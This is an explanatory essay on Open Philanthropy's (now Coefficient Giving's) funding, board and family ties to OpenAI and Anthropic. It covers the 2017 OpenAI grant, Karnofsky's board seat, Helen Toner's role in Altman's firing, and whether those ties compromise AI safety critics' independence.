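# Open Philanthropy's Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and the Independence of AI Safety Critics

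## The funder, the two companies and what counts as a conflict of interest

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a US philanthropic organisation that looks for good uses of wealthy donors' money and directs grants accordingly. Since 2015 it has backed work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Most of its money comes from one married couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reproduces a New York Times article that names Moskovitz as the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits.

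The organisation and the couple also have ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models (known in the field as frontier labs). Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a large grant in 2017 and got a seat on its board. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and once ran it, is married to Anthropic's president. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that he now works there too. Critics worry that groups that depend on this money will be too lenient with the two companies.

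### The couple, the foundation and the organisation

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, which he led until 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Dustin Moskovitz* page. He and Tuna created a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. They have since given away more than $5 billion through it, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 Stanford PACS interview with Tuna. Good Ventures has no staff. Tuna recalls in the interview that most people told the couple to give to whatever they felt passionate about, which didn't get them very far. She says they looked for researchers to work with instead of hiring their own.

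Tuna and Moskovitz found GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had launched in 2007 to recommend charities with strong evidence behind them. Karnofsky (2017) describes what followed in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*. In 2011 GiveWell set up a research arm, GiveWell Labs, that would consider any cause, and worked on it with Tuna and Moskovitz. The partners renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. It separated from GiveWell on 1 June 2017 (press accounts often give 2017 as the founding year, probably for this reason). One reason for the split was that Open Philanthropy did much more debatable work than GiveWell, and Karnofsky didn't want the controversy to affect GiveWell's reputation.

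The new organisation was a limited liability company, not a charity, so it could recommend investments and political contributions as well as charitable grants. This also meant it would not file the public tax forms that nonprofits file, though the nonprofits that paid the grants still would.

Open Philanthropy announced its current name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025, saying it wanted to serve more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $100 million in 2024, and Tuna puts the 2025 figure at over $200 million. But Good Ventures, the founding partner, is still the largest, and Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* page still describes the organisation as Good Ventures' "outsourced foundation staff".

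### The two companies

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In its founding statement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) promised to work for the benefit of humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and listed donors, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel, who had together committed $1 billion. According to an early mission page that Open Philanthropy archived, OpenAI had only 60 full-time staff. The 2017 grant therefore went to a research charity, although OpenAI is now one of the largest businesses in the industry.

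Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. One was Dario Amodei, a vice president whose departure OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December 2020. His sister Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president. Former employees told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also said that Dario Amodei and Altman didn't get on. Many of Anthropic's early staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. The movement also supplied much of the thinking behind Open Philanthropy.

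So the funder and the company drew on the same fairly small community, and some of the ties between them predate the company. Anthropic (2021) announced its first big funding round on 28 May 2021, raising $124 million from investors who included Moskovitz. The company went public five and a half years later. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes the initial public offering as the largest in history. By Nolan's figures, the company's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by late November.

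### Who decides on a grant, and who pays

Open Philanthropy staff have long said that they "recommend" grants, which accurately describes the legal arrangement. The company that employs them generally doesn't pay grantees. It sends a recommendation to another body, which checks the legal side and formally decides whether to pay. That body may be the Good Ventures Foundation or a public charity within the Coefficient Giving group. It may also be a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity whose donor can advise on how the money is used but no longer owns it.

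On paper, then, whoever holds the money has the last word. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* gives a number that shows how little this means in practice: over 99.5% of the grants that staff have conditionally approved went on to receive funding, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked for the cancellation or delay. The real decision comes earlier, inside the organisation, and it usually goes like this:

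1. A member of staff, the grant investigator, spots a person or group worth funding and gets in touch. Open calls for applications exist, but staff find most grantees themselves.
2. If senior colleagues like the idea, the investigator spends one to three months on it. The would-be grantee puts in about 20 hours.
3. The investigator writes up the case, and a manager and the senior leadership approve it or turn it down, often within a week or two.
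4. The paying body does its checks and sends the money.
5. When the grant is about to run out, the investigator may start again and look at a renewal.

A grantee that wants continued funding therefore has to satisfy a handful of people every time a grant ends.

The donors used to be closer to these decisions than they appear to be now. According to an account of its process that Open Philanthropy updated in March 2017, a standard grant needed approval from both Karnofsky, then executive director, and Tuna, then president. Under a "50/40/10 rule", they had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of each specialist's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% could go ahead without meeting either condition. So when Open Philanthropy made the OpenAI grant, Tuna was both one of its two main donors and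 one of the two people who approved grants.

The current process doesn't list a donor among the approvers, and Tuna told Stanford PACS that on AI she had come to trust the colleagues closest to the subject, even where their direction felt less intuitive to her. But she and Moskovitz are still on the company's board of managers. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* page lists Tuna as chair, alongside Moskovitz, Hassenfeld and the chief executive, Alexander Berger. The 2017 board had the same four managers plus Karnofsky. Before the renaming, Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page also noted that the couple covered the organisation's running costs, so they were paying the investigators as well as the grantees.

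The ties to the two companies involve people in different roles. Karnofsky was a decision-maker while he worked at Open Philanthropy, whereas the Anthropic shares belonged to the donors. Open Philanthropy can reassign a grant when an employee has a conflict of interest, but that doesn't remove a donor's conflict, because the money is still his. Defenders of the funder can fairly say that Moskovitz doesn't pick the AI safety grants, but critics can fairly reply that the people who pick them answer to a board on which he and his wife hold two of the four seats.

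### What a conflict of interest is

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* defines a conflict of interest, slightly circularly, as a real or perceived conflict between what someone stands to gain privately and their official duties at the organisation. More helpfully, the policy says it addresses situations in which gain for oneself, one's family or other close relations *could* improperly influence a decision or make it look unfair. A conflict of interest is therefore a position in which a private interest could improperly influence an official judgement, whether or not it does.

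The policy refers to "actual, potential, or perceived" conflicts. These three terms are standard, and the University of Glasgow's *Conflicts of interest policy* also uses them. To see how they differ, suppose a grant investigator has a brother who runs a small AI safety charity.

- If the charity comes up for a grant and she is the one assessing it, the conflict is actual. She has the private interest and the official decision at the same time.
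- If the charity works in her area but nobody has proposed funding it, the conflict is potential. The interest is there and the decision may come.
- If a colleague assesses the charity and she has no say at all, but outsiders see the family name and suspect a favour, the conflict is perceived.

She has done nothing wrong in any of these cases. She may be fair to her brother's charity, or harder on it than on the others for fear of looking biased. Nobody else can check, and she may not be able to tell either. This is why rules on conflicts are based on a person's position and don't require proof of bad motives. The usual remedy is recusal, which means withdrawing from the decision. When GiveWell's board unanimously approved Open Philanthropy's separation from GiveWell in April 2017, the conflicted directors were left out of the vote, and nobody took that as an accusation against them.

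Showing that a conflict of interest exists therefore doesn't show that it corrupted a decision. Replying that the people involved are honest doesn't rebut the claim that they have a conflict, because that claim isn't about their honesty.

The funder's definition covers only individuals with official duties at the funder, but organisations can have conflicts too. Under the MHRA's *Corporate Conflicts of Interest Policy Procedure*, the British medicines regulator has a corporate conflict wherever its other interests might influence, or seem to influence, its decisions. A funder that pays a company's watchdogs, and whose main donors own part of that company, is much closer to this case than to that of the investigator with the brother. The grantees also have a conflict, because a researcher deciding how harshly to write about Anthropic has a private interest in next year's grant. A policy for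 the funder's staff doesn't cover that researcher.

### Three claims inside one charge

People who say this money has "captured" AI safety groups are usually making three claims: that the ties exist, that the groups depend on the money, and that this dependence changes what the groups say in public. Someone could consistently accept the first claim and reject the other two, and the kind of evidence differs for each.

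Grant records, company announcements, lists of board members and published disclosures can settle whether the ties exist. They can also count against a tie, by showing that it was smaller than alleged or had ended by the time it is supposed to have mattered. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and joined Anthropic in January 2025, so his job at Anthropic never overlapped with his power over grants (his marriage is a separate matter). According to the article in Jacobine, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesman wouldn't name it, and how far the move weakens the tie depends a good deal on who controls the nonprofit.

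Evidence that a group depends on the funder would be a large share of its income coming from the funder over several years, with nobody else likely to step in. Mixed income would count against it, and so would cases of groups that lost a grant and carried on much as before. For comparison, GiveWell (2017) caps the funder's support at 20% of GiveWell's operating expenses. A safety group at that level can risk annoying its funder in a way that a group at 80% can't. Other donors may also have ties to the companies. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. A group that replaced Good Ventures money with theirs would depend less on the funder and more on Anthropic.

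The claim about speech is the hardest to test. It would gain support if funded groups were consistently gentler than unfunded groups about the same conduct by the same company, if a group's tone changed after its first grant, or if people described criticism they had held back. It would lose support if funded groups attacked the companies and still had their grants renewed. But comparing funded with unfunded groups has a problem. Grant investigators choose most of the grantees themselves, so they may have chosen people who were already milder. The difference would then be a selection effect, and the money would not have changed what anyone thought or said. Self-censorship, where people withhold criticism they believe because they fear the consequences, poses the opposite problem, since it leaves nothing on the record.

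Isolated examples are weak evidence for or against the charge. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", but his remark is relevant only if we know who funds his work.

Comparing criticism of the two companies could help a little to separate the explanations. The couple invested in Anthropic, whereas Moskovitz, according to the Times article, fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business. If grantees soften their criticism for fear of upsetting the donors, they should be much gentler towards Anthropic than towards OpenAI. Equal gentleness towards both would suggest some other cause, such as wanting to keep access to the companies. Even a clear gap wouldn't be conclusive, because Anthropic might have earned milder criticism by behaving better. The test is also weaker because Moskovitz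 has said publicly that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing", so a grantee who has read that has somewhat less reason to think that criticising Anthropic would displease him.

### Main events, 2017 to November 2026

- **2017:** Open Philanthropy awards OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joins OpenAI's board.
- **1 June 2017:** Open Philanthropy separates from GiveWell.
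- **29 December 2020:** OpenAI announces Dario Amodei's departure.
- **2021:** Seven former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- **2021:** Karnofsky's time on OpenAI's board ends.
- **28 May 2021:** Anthropic announces a $124 million funding round, with Moskovitz among the investors.
- **April 2024:** Karnofsky leaves Open Philanthropy.
- **January 2025:** Karnofsky joins Anthropic's staff.
- **Early 2025:** Moskovitz and Tuna transfer their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit that their spokesman later declines to name.
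- **18 November 2025:** Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- **19 November 2026:** Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq after an offering at $83 a share that raised $81.3 billion.

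## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and what the board seat did

In June 2015, before OpenAI had a name, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk a plan for an AI lab. He suggested that five people decide how to use its technology: Musk, himself, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Moskovitz. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. By November the plan had changed, and Moskovitz was no longer on the list. His money reached OpenAI through the 2017 grant, and Karnofsky joined the board as part of the deal.

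### What Open Philanthropy wanted for its money

Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for the grant that March. OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years as general support, which it could spend however it liked. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about narrower funding, for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal, so the partnership seems to have been the funder's idea.

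Open Philanthropy made clear that it wanted a relationship with OpenAI more than it wanted to pay for OpenAI's research. It thought general support would probably do some good by itself, but the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It reasoned that if anyone built transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did), it would probably be one of the few groups in industry that were trying to, were ahead in research and employed top people. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI lab, fitted that description best. A funder close to such a group could encourage safety work there, help make the subject respectable in the wider field, and have some say in policy discussions if the technology looked near. It would also learn a lot about AI research.

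Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), intensive analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. When OpenAI launched, it talked a lot about distributing AI as widely as possible, which Open Philanthropy thought might turn out badly if some breakthroughs needed to stay secret. By March 2017 Open Philanthropy was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements" with OpenAI, though it expected more to come up.

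Open Philanthropy also expected the size of the grant to surprise people, and warned that it couldn't fully explain its reasoning. The case it made relied mostly on unlikely but important possibilities. Transformative AI might come within 20 years, and in that case OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that only worked on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also argued that nobody can plan well ten years ahead, so a close relationship with a leading lab looked better than any single line of research. It added that it usually avoids supplying too much of one organisation's income, and that OpenAI had plenty of other money. It conceded in brackets that this was less true of its other grantees in the field, so it already knew in 2017 that other AI safety groups depended on it more than it liked.

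It planned an informal review each year and a fuller one at the end of the three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It listed three questions to follow up:

- Had the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups?
- How closely did the funder and OpenAI's leaders agree on the main risks?

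### The advisers in the house

The page ends with two sentences disclosing relationships. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The advisers may matter more than the engagement, which is the part of this passage people usually quote. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and it consulted the advisers again while working on the grant. At least two of them, Amodei and Christiano, worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy didn't name the others or explain how much influence these two had. They may have stayed out of any discussion of their own employer, but Open Philanthropy didn't say so. It also didn't describe any recusal by Karnofsky, who ran the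 organisation, was one of the two people who approved its grants, and was about to join OpenAI's board.

Under the funder's current policy, this was an actual conflict of interest. That doesn't mean the judgement was wrong. In hindsight, OpenAI and DeepMind were an excellent guess at which labs would matter, and in early 2017 few people could have advised on the question and had no friends at either lab. We know about the household only because Open Philanthropy chose to disclose it (it changed its disclosure policy in August 2017).

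OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before it was published, so it is less useful as evidence of what Open Philanthropy privately thought. A reader can't tell whether the remark about having no clear disagreements was Open Philanthropy's honest view or a more polite version acceptable to both organizations.

### Hoffman's argument that the grant bought endorsement

Some people thought the board seat was a bargain, because Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was only about 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had committed. The blogger Ben Hoffman disagreed. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if $30 million hardly mattered to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else for the seat, most obviously Open Philanthropy's backing. The leading funder of AI safety work would now visibly support OpenAI, and OpenAI would in turn lend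 the funder credibility by treating it as a serious partner. By Hoffman's count, the grant was also larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which he took as a put-down to the other groups. One of his readers remembered commenters on the tech forum Hacker News calling it a slap in the face to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety organisation that had received a sixtieth as much.

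One good reply to Hoffman came from Aceso Under Glass, a commenter who disclosed a friendship with the person who most closely linked the two organisations. The commenter complained that Hoffman treated the arrangement as social manoeuvring without showing that it was. OpenAI had famous founders and was getting all the talent it wanted, so it didn't seem to need Open Philanthropy's blessing. The commenter suggested that OpenAI might have given Karnofsky the seat for nothing because it valued his input, and only pretended to charge so that it could turn other organisations away. Hoffman replied that most of this was probably true, but that it added to his explanation more than it offered an alternative. He argued that if OpenAI had only wanted advice, it could have invited Karnofsky to talk.

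Another commenter pointed out that the billion dollars had been pledged, not necessarily received, so $30 million might be a significant share of what OpenAI really had. Hoffman objected to the donation whether or not it made OpenAI substantially bigger. If it did, he said, his earlier objection applied, because he thought OpenAI's mission increased the risk from AI and expanding it was a poor way to promote safety.

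The commenter was right about the money. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Fortune (2024), it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else as a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's grant was therefore about a fifth of the total, and nearly as much as Musk gave. The timing also helped. OpenAI says Musk withheld funding in late 2017 during an argument over control, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations.

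Hoffman's argument that the price was trivial fails, because the grant was a significant sum. But its size also strengthens the simpler complaint against Open Philanthropy, that the grant helped build a frontier lab. And the grant could have been a real endorsement of OpenAI whatever its size. Open Philanthropy listed legitimacy among the benefits it hoped for, though it meant legitimacy for safety work and not for OpenAI.

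When someone asked who was supposed to be impressed, Hoffman said he was worried about a newcomer a year later who wanted to put resources into AI safety, not about people who already followed the subject. The newcomer would see that Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI as part of its safety work, that it also funded the other safety organisations, and that those organisations hadn't spoken out clearly about OpenAI's problems. The newcomer would conclude that everyone agreed OpenAI was fine. This could happen without anyone taking a bribe or lying, because outsiders would misread the grantees' silence, whatever their reason for keeping quiet. Hoffman didn't name a grantee that had withheld criticism, so in April 2017 this was a fairly specific prediction.

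### Karnofsky's four years on the board

The earliest record of Karnofsky as a director is from September 2017. OpenAI's leaders and Musk had spent the summer discussing whether to make OpenAI a for-profit company, and Musk broke off the talks on 20 September. Two days later Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, emailed him a summary of a conversation with Altman. Altman had told her that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered a more substantial sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but hadn't firmly committed. Altman "threw out a $100M figure".

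Zilis was relaying Altman's account of what Karnofsky said, and Altman was trying to show that donations could pay for the lab, so the $100 million may have been mostly hope. But she wrote it privately at the time and had no reason to flatter Karnofsky. If her account is roughly right, he objected to OpenAI's commercial turn within months of joining the board and was willing to use the funder's money to resist it. Open Philanthropy had said it wanted the seat for this kind of purpose.

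The board seat probably didn't decide anything in autumn 2017. OpenAI says it stayed a nonprofit then because its leaders wouldn't give Musk the absolute control he demanded. In March 2019, however, it created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their money for the first round, and anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement, which lists Karnofsky as one of eight directors, five of whom weren't employees. Only a minority of the board could hold financial stakes in the company, and directors with a stake couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

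On paper, this made the outside directors more important than they had been in 2017, since they were now the ones supposed to say no to investors. Karnofsky wasn't ideal for the job because his wife had joined OpenAI's staff in 2018, and he has since disclosed a financial interest in OpenAI through her. It isn't clear from the draft whether a spouse's shares counted as a stake under the board's rule. It also isn't publicly known how he voted on the new structure or what he thought of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019.

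People close to Open Philanthropy have made general claims about Karnofsky's influence. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of them, who had reviewed messages from 2016 and discussed the matter with him, wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to think about them. This person wasn't sure what else they could legally share, and noted that it's hard to show what any one director changed. Another participant remembered an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the board seat had led to good changes which a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing.

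This evidence is weak, because it comes from people with an interest in the answer and doesn't identify any decision that the board seat changed. But directors normally can't discuss board business, so we'd expect little public evidence even if Karnofsky had been very effective.

In 2022, after Karnofsky had left the board, someone asked him about non-disparagement agreements at OpenAI, which stop former employees from criticising the company. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI used them and that he hadn't signed one. In 2024 it came out that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign them or risk losing their shares. Karnofsky can hardly be blamed if this started after he left, but if OpenAI was already doing it before 2021, then a director with special responsibility for safety and governance had missed a rule that kept safety researchers from speaking freely.

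The hardest test of the board seat probably came at the end of Karnofsky's term. In *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison quotes a New York Times report that the scientist who left to form Anthropic, evidently Dario Amodei, first went to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. They failed and left. Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI announced Amodei's departure, so he was presumably one of the people they appealed to. He was also Amodei's brother-in-law. If he supported the researchers, he was siding with family against the chief executive. If he stayed out of it, they lost the director most likely to sympathise with their safety concerns. In either case, the seat was least useful during this dispute, when it mattered most. The quoted passage doesn't mention Karnofsky.

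Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped launch Anthropic. By then the three years of funding had run out. Open Philanthropy had planned an in-depth review for the end of that period but had never promised to publish it, and no review seems to have appeared. In April 2024 the grant page still ended with the disclosures and a short list of sources, as it had in 2017.

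### Helen Toner and the paper about Anthropic

Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board later in 2021. She had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy and then moved to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy had paid to set up. People often call her Karnofsky's successor, and some have guessed that he put her forward. They may well be right, but the grant page contains no mention of a right for Open Philanthropy to name a replacement. Her ties to Open Philanthropy were her past job there and its funding of her employer, and they were considerably weaker than Karnofsky's had been.

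In October 2023, while she was on OpenAI's board, Helen Toner published a CSET paper with two colleagues on how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. They argued that one does this by accepting a loss. One of their examples was Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, which had held back its chatbot Claude until a competitor released something similar. They compared this favorably with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which they thought had pushed other companies into cutting corners.

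Altman objected, and so did Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director. Lawyers for Musk and for OpenAI questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he no longer remembered what the criticism of OpenAI was, but he did remember that Toner had praised Anthropic. He had found that strange and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He and Altman discussed asking her to leave the board, and at one point Sutskever supported the idea.

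Sutskever and Toner were on the same side a few weeks later, when the board fired Altman on 17 November. The paper probably contributed indirectly. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had misled other directors to get her removed over it, which further damaged their trust in him. In her resignation statement, Toner (2023) wrote that the firing was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". In an interview summarised by Fortune (2023), she said the issue was a lack of trust, not AI safety.

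Sutskever's testimony supports her. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the request of the outside directors he wrote a 52-page memo, much of it based on screenshots from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he thought the board should fire Altman. He also admitted that he'd relied on second-hand information and hadn't checked some of it. When the lawsuit came to trial in 2026, Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and hadn't always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

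The weekend after the firing provides the best evidence for anyone who suspects that the board was working for Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors that weekend about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited about the idea but saw practical problems with it. The talks ended almost immediately. Drew also reported this testimony in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but none of the other directors opposed it, and he recalled Toner as the most supportive.

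Toner confirmed some of this at the trial. Lopatto (2026), covering it live for The Verge, reported that the board had also discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Toner called this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever recalled that, during the same period, executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would go against its mission. He said Toner replied to the effect that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. Altman returned within days, and Toner and another outside director, Tasha McCauley, left the board.

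### Independent critic or friend of Anthropic?

In a few minutes of questioning, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy, then about Karnofsky, and then about Karnofsky's wife and Anthropic, clearly wanting the court to see a plot. Sutskever knew only vaguely about Toner's connection, and agreed that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei. He didn't testify that any of these links had affected anyone's vote, or that Karnofsky or Open Philanthropy had anything to do with the firing.

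The order of events makes it harder to believe that Toner removed Altman for Anthropic's benefit. Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had wanted Altman gone for a year. He had supported pushing Toner out in October, and he hated the idea of a merger with Anthropic. Adam D'Angelo, the outside director who most likely asked him for the memo, runs the question-and-answer site Quora and had no comparable tie to Open Philanthropy. The merger came up only after the firing, when the board urgently needed someone to run the company. Anthropic's leaders had run large parts of OpenAI before, so they would have been a fairly natural choice even without the marriage linking Anthropic to Open Philanthropy.

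Toner did think well of Anthropic. She praised it in print and, if Sutskever's memory is right, was keener than anyone else on putting it in charge of OpenAI. She was also a real critic of OpenAI, and her criticism nearly led to her removal from the board a month before she lost her seat.

This is evidence against the broadest version of the charge, that people close to this money go easy on AI companies in general. Open Philanthropy grants partly funded Toner's employer, and she criticised a company that Open Philanthropy had backed with $30 million. But by 2023 Open Philanthropy's main donors owned part of Anthropic and had no similar reason to protect OpenAI. A person who wanted to please them could have written exactly what she wrote. So her case doesn't show whether she would have been equally free to criticise Anthropic, which is the harder question.

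A more mundane explanation is also possible, which is that Toner knew OpenAI from the inside and Anthropic from the outside. She had watched OpenAI as a board member for two years and had argued with Altman for much of that time, according to Fortune. Board members see their own company's faults up close, which can make a rival look better by comparison.

### Was the grant a mistake?

Karnofsky defended the grant in an early 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that, other things being equal, faster AI progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also set some good precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He considered the grant separately from whether OpenAI was good for the world, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He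 seems to have counted it among Open Philanthropy's better grants, though that sentence is garbled in the version of the transcript that circulated.

Whether the grant sped OpenAI up depends on what would have happened without it. The person on the funder's side who had reviewed the old messages thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started anyway. More likely, in this person's view, it would have run short of cash sooner and moved up its 2019 fundraising and the creation of the for-profit company, so the grant might even have slowed things down a little. Critics in the same discussion replied that an AI lab with less money runs fewer experiments and is less likely to get the impressive result that attracts the next investor. They added that OpenAI might also have had to accept worse terms from another funder.

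The donation figures support the critics somewhat. OpenAI spent roughly $32 million in 2017, so $10 million a year was nearly a third of its budget at a time when Musk was withholding his share. That must have paid for some research. But Reid Hoffman stepped in when Musk stopped, which suggests that other donors would have replaced at least part of Open Philanthropy's money. Even some critics thought the money mattered less than the people. If the funder's approval encouraged talented effective altruists to join OpenAI, their labour was probably worth far more to the company than $30 million. This is Hoffman's endorsement argument applied to employees instead of donors. Nobody has measured how many of them would have joined anyway.

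Opinions of the grant got harsher after the board crisis. In 2024 a post on the forum LessWrong argued that OpenAI was plainly putting new capabilities ahead of safety, and that this was always the likely outcome because people rarely turn down huge profits and power. It also argued that decision-makers who face no consequences will keep making terrible decisions. The author concluded that nobody involved in recommending the grant should have any further role in AI safety decisions. When pressed for details, the author added that the board had failed to get rid of Altman, and that the grant had helped OpenAI look safer than it was and led people to take jobs there. The same money could have run an organisation the size of MIRI for roughly a decade.

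The argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A reasonable bet can still lose, and several people replied that funders who are removed for every bad result will soon stop taking risks. One of them noted that prediction markets gave Altman's removal a fair chance of lasting. If it had, the same critics might be calling the board seat a triumph. This is a decent point, although it assumes the grant was responsible for Toner's vote, and nobody has shown that the grant put her on the board.

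A better complaint in the same discussion was that Open Philanthropy had chosen a director whose family ties forced him off OpenAI's board once his relatives started a competitor. A nominee without such ties could have stayed, and if the seat was worth $30 million in 2017, it was worth far more by 2021. Open Philanthropy couldn't have foreseen Anthropic in 2017, but it did know that its nominee lived with two of OpenAI's researchers and was about to marry into the family of one of them.

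Another participant suggested judging leaders by how they treat criticism rather than by how their bets turn out. By that standard, Open Philanthropy's record is mixed. In 2017 it published its reasoning, its doubts and some embarrassing personal details, which is more than most foundations do, but it did not later publish an assessment of its largest AI safety grant. Outsiders can answer two of its three follow-up questions. OpenAI was certainly still a leading lab, and Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's leaders did not stay in agreement, given Karnofsky's reported annoyance in 2017 and Moskovitz's later falling-out with them. Only Open Philanthropy and OpenAI can answer the third question, whether the partnership changed anything OpenAI did.

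Musk's lawsuit didn't settle the question either. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, which put the company's value at $852 billion.

In September 2026 Christiano, one of the two housemates from the 2017 disclosure, announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. His reasons are close to the ones Open Philanthropy gave nine years earlier: the danger is serious, OpenAI matters, and someone on the inside might help. But he was much blunter about the company. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices", and that the rest of the world should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders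 can verify.

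## Family, household and career ties to Anthropic's leadership

Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board in 2021 because his wife had helped start a rival, Anthropic, but he continued to run Open Philanthropy. There is a fair reason to treat the two jobs differently, since OpenAI's directors see information that would be useful to Anthropic, whereas a grantmaker competes with neither company. But Open Philanthropy funded many potential critics of Anthropic while its head was married to Anthropic's president.

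Daniela Amodei had a small part in Open Philanthropy's origins, about a decade before she co-founded Anthropic. When Karnofsky announced in April 2024 that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz thanked her in a comment for "luring him to San Francisco" about fourteen years earlier for his first meeting with Moskovitz and Tuna.

### Karnofsky at the funder

Karnofsky's power over grants overlapped with his wife's job at Anthropic mainly from early 2021 until he took leave in early 2023. Anthropic's critics had less to criticize in those years because the company didn't release Claude to the public until March 2023. People who thought it was a mistake to found another frontier lab at all did have grounds for complaint, but they would have been criticizing the wife of someone with power over grants.

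Karnofsky took the leave to work on AI safety standards, meaning rules about the tests and protections a company needs before it builds or releases a dangerous model. He expected companies to apply them to themselves first, with governments perhaps enforcing them later. A worried reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that companies can easily write rules that mostly serve to look helpful and keep governments away, and that a conflict of interest could easily sway decisions about regulating these companies. The reader also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had largely stopped publishing relationship disclosures in 2017, under Karnofsky.

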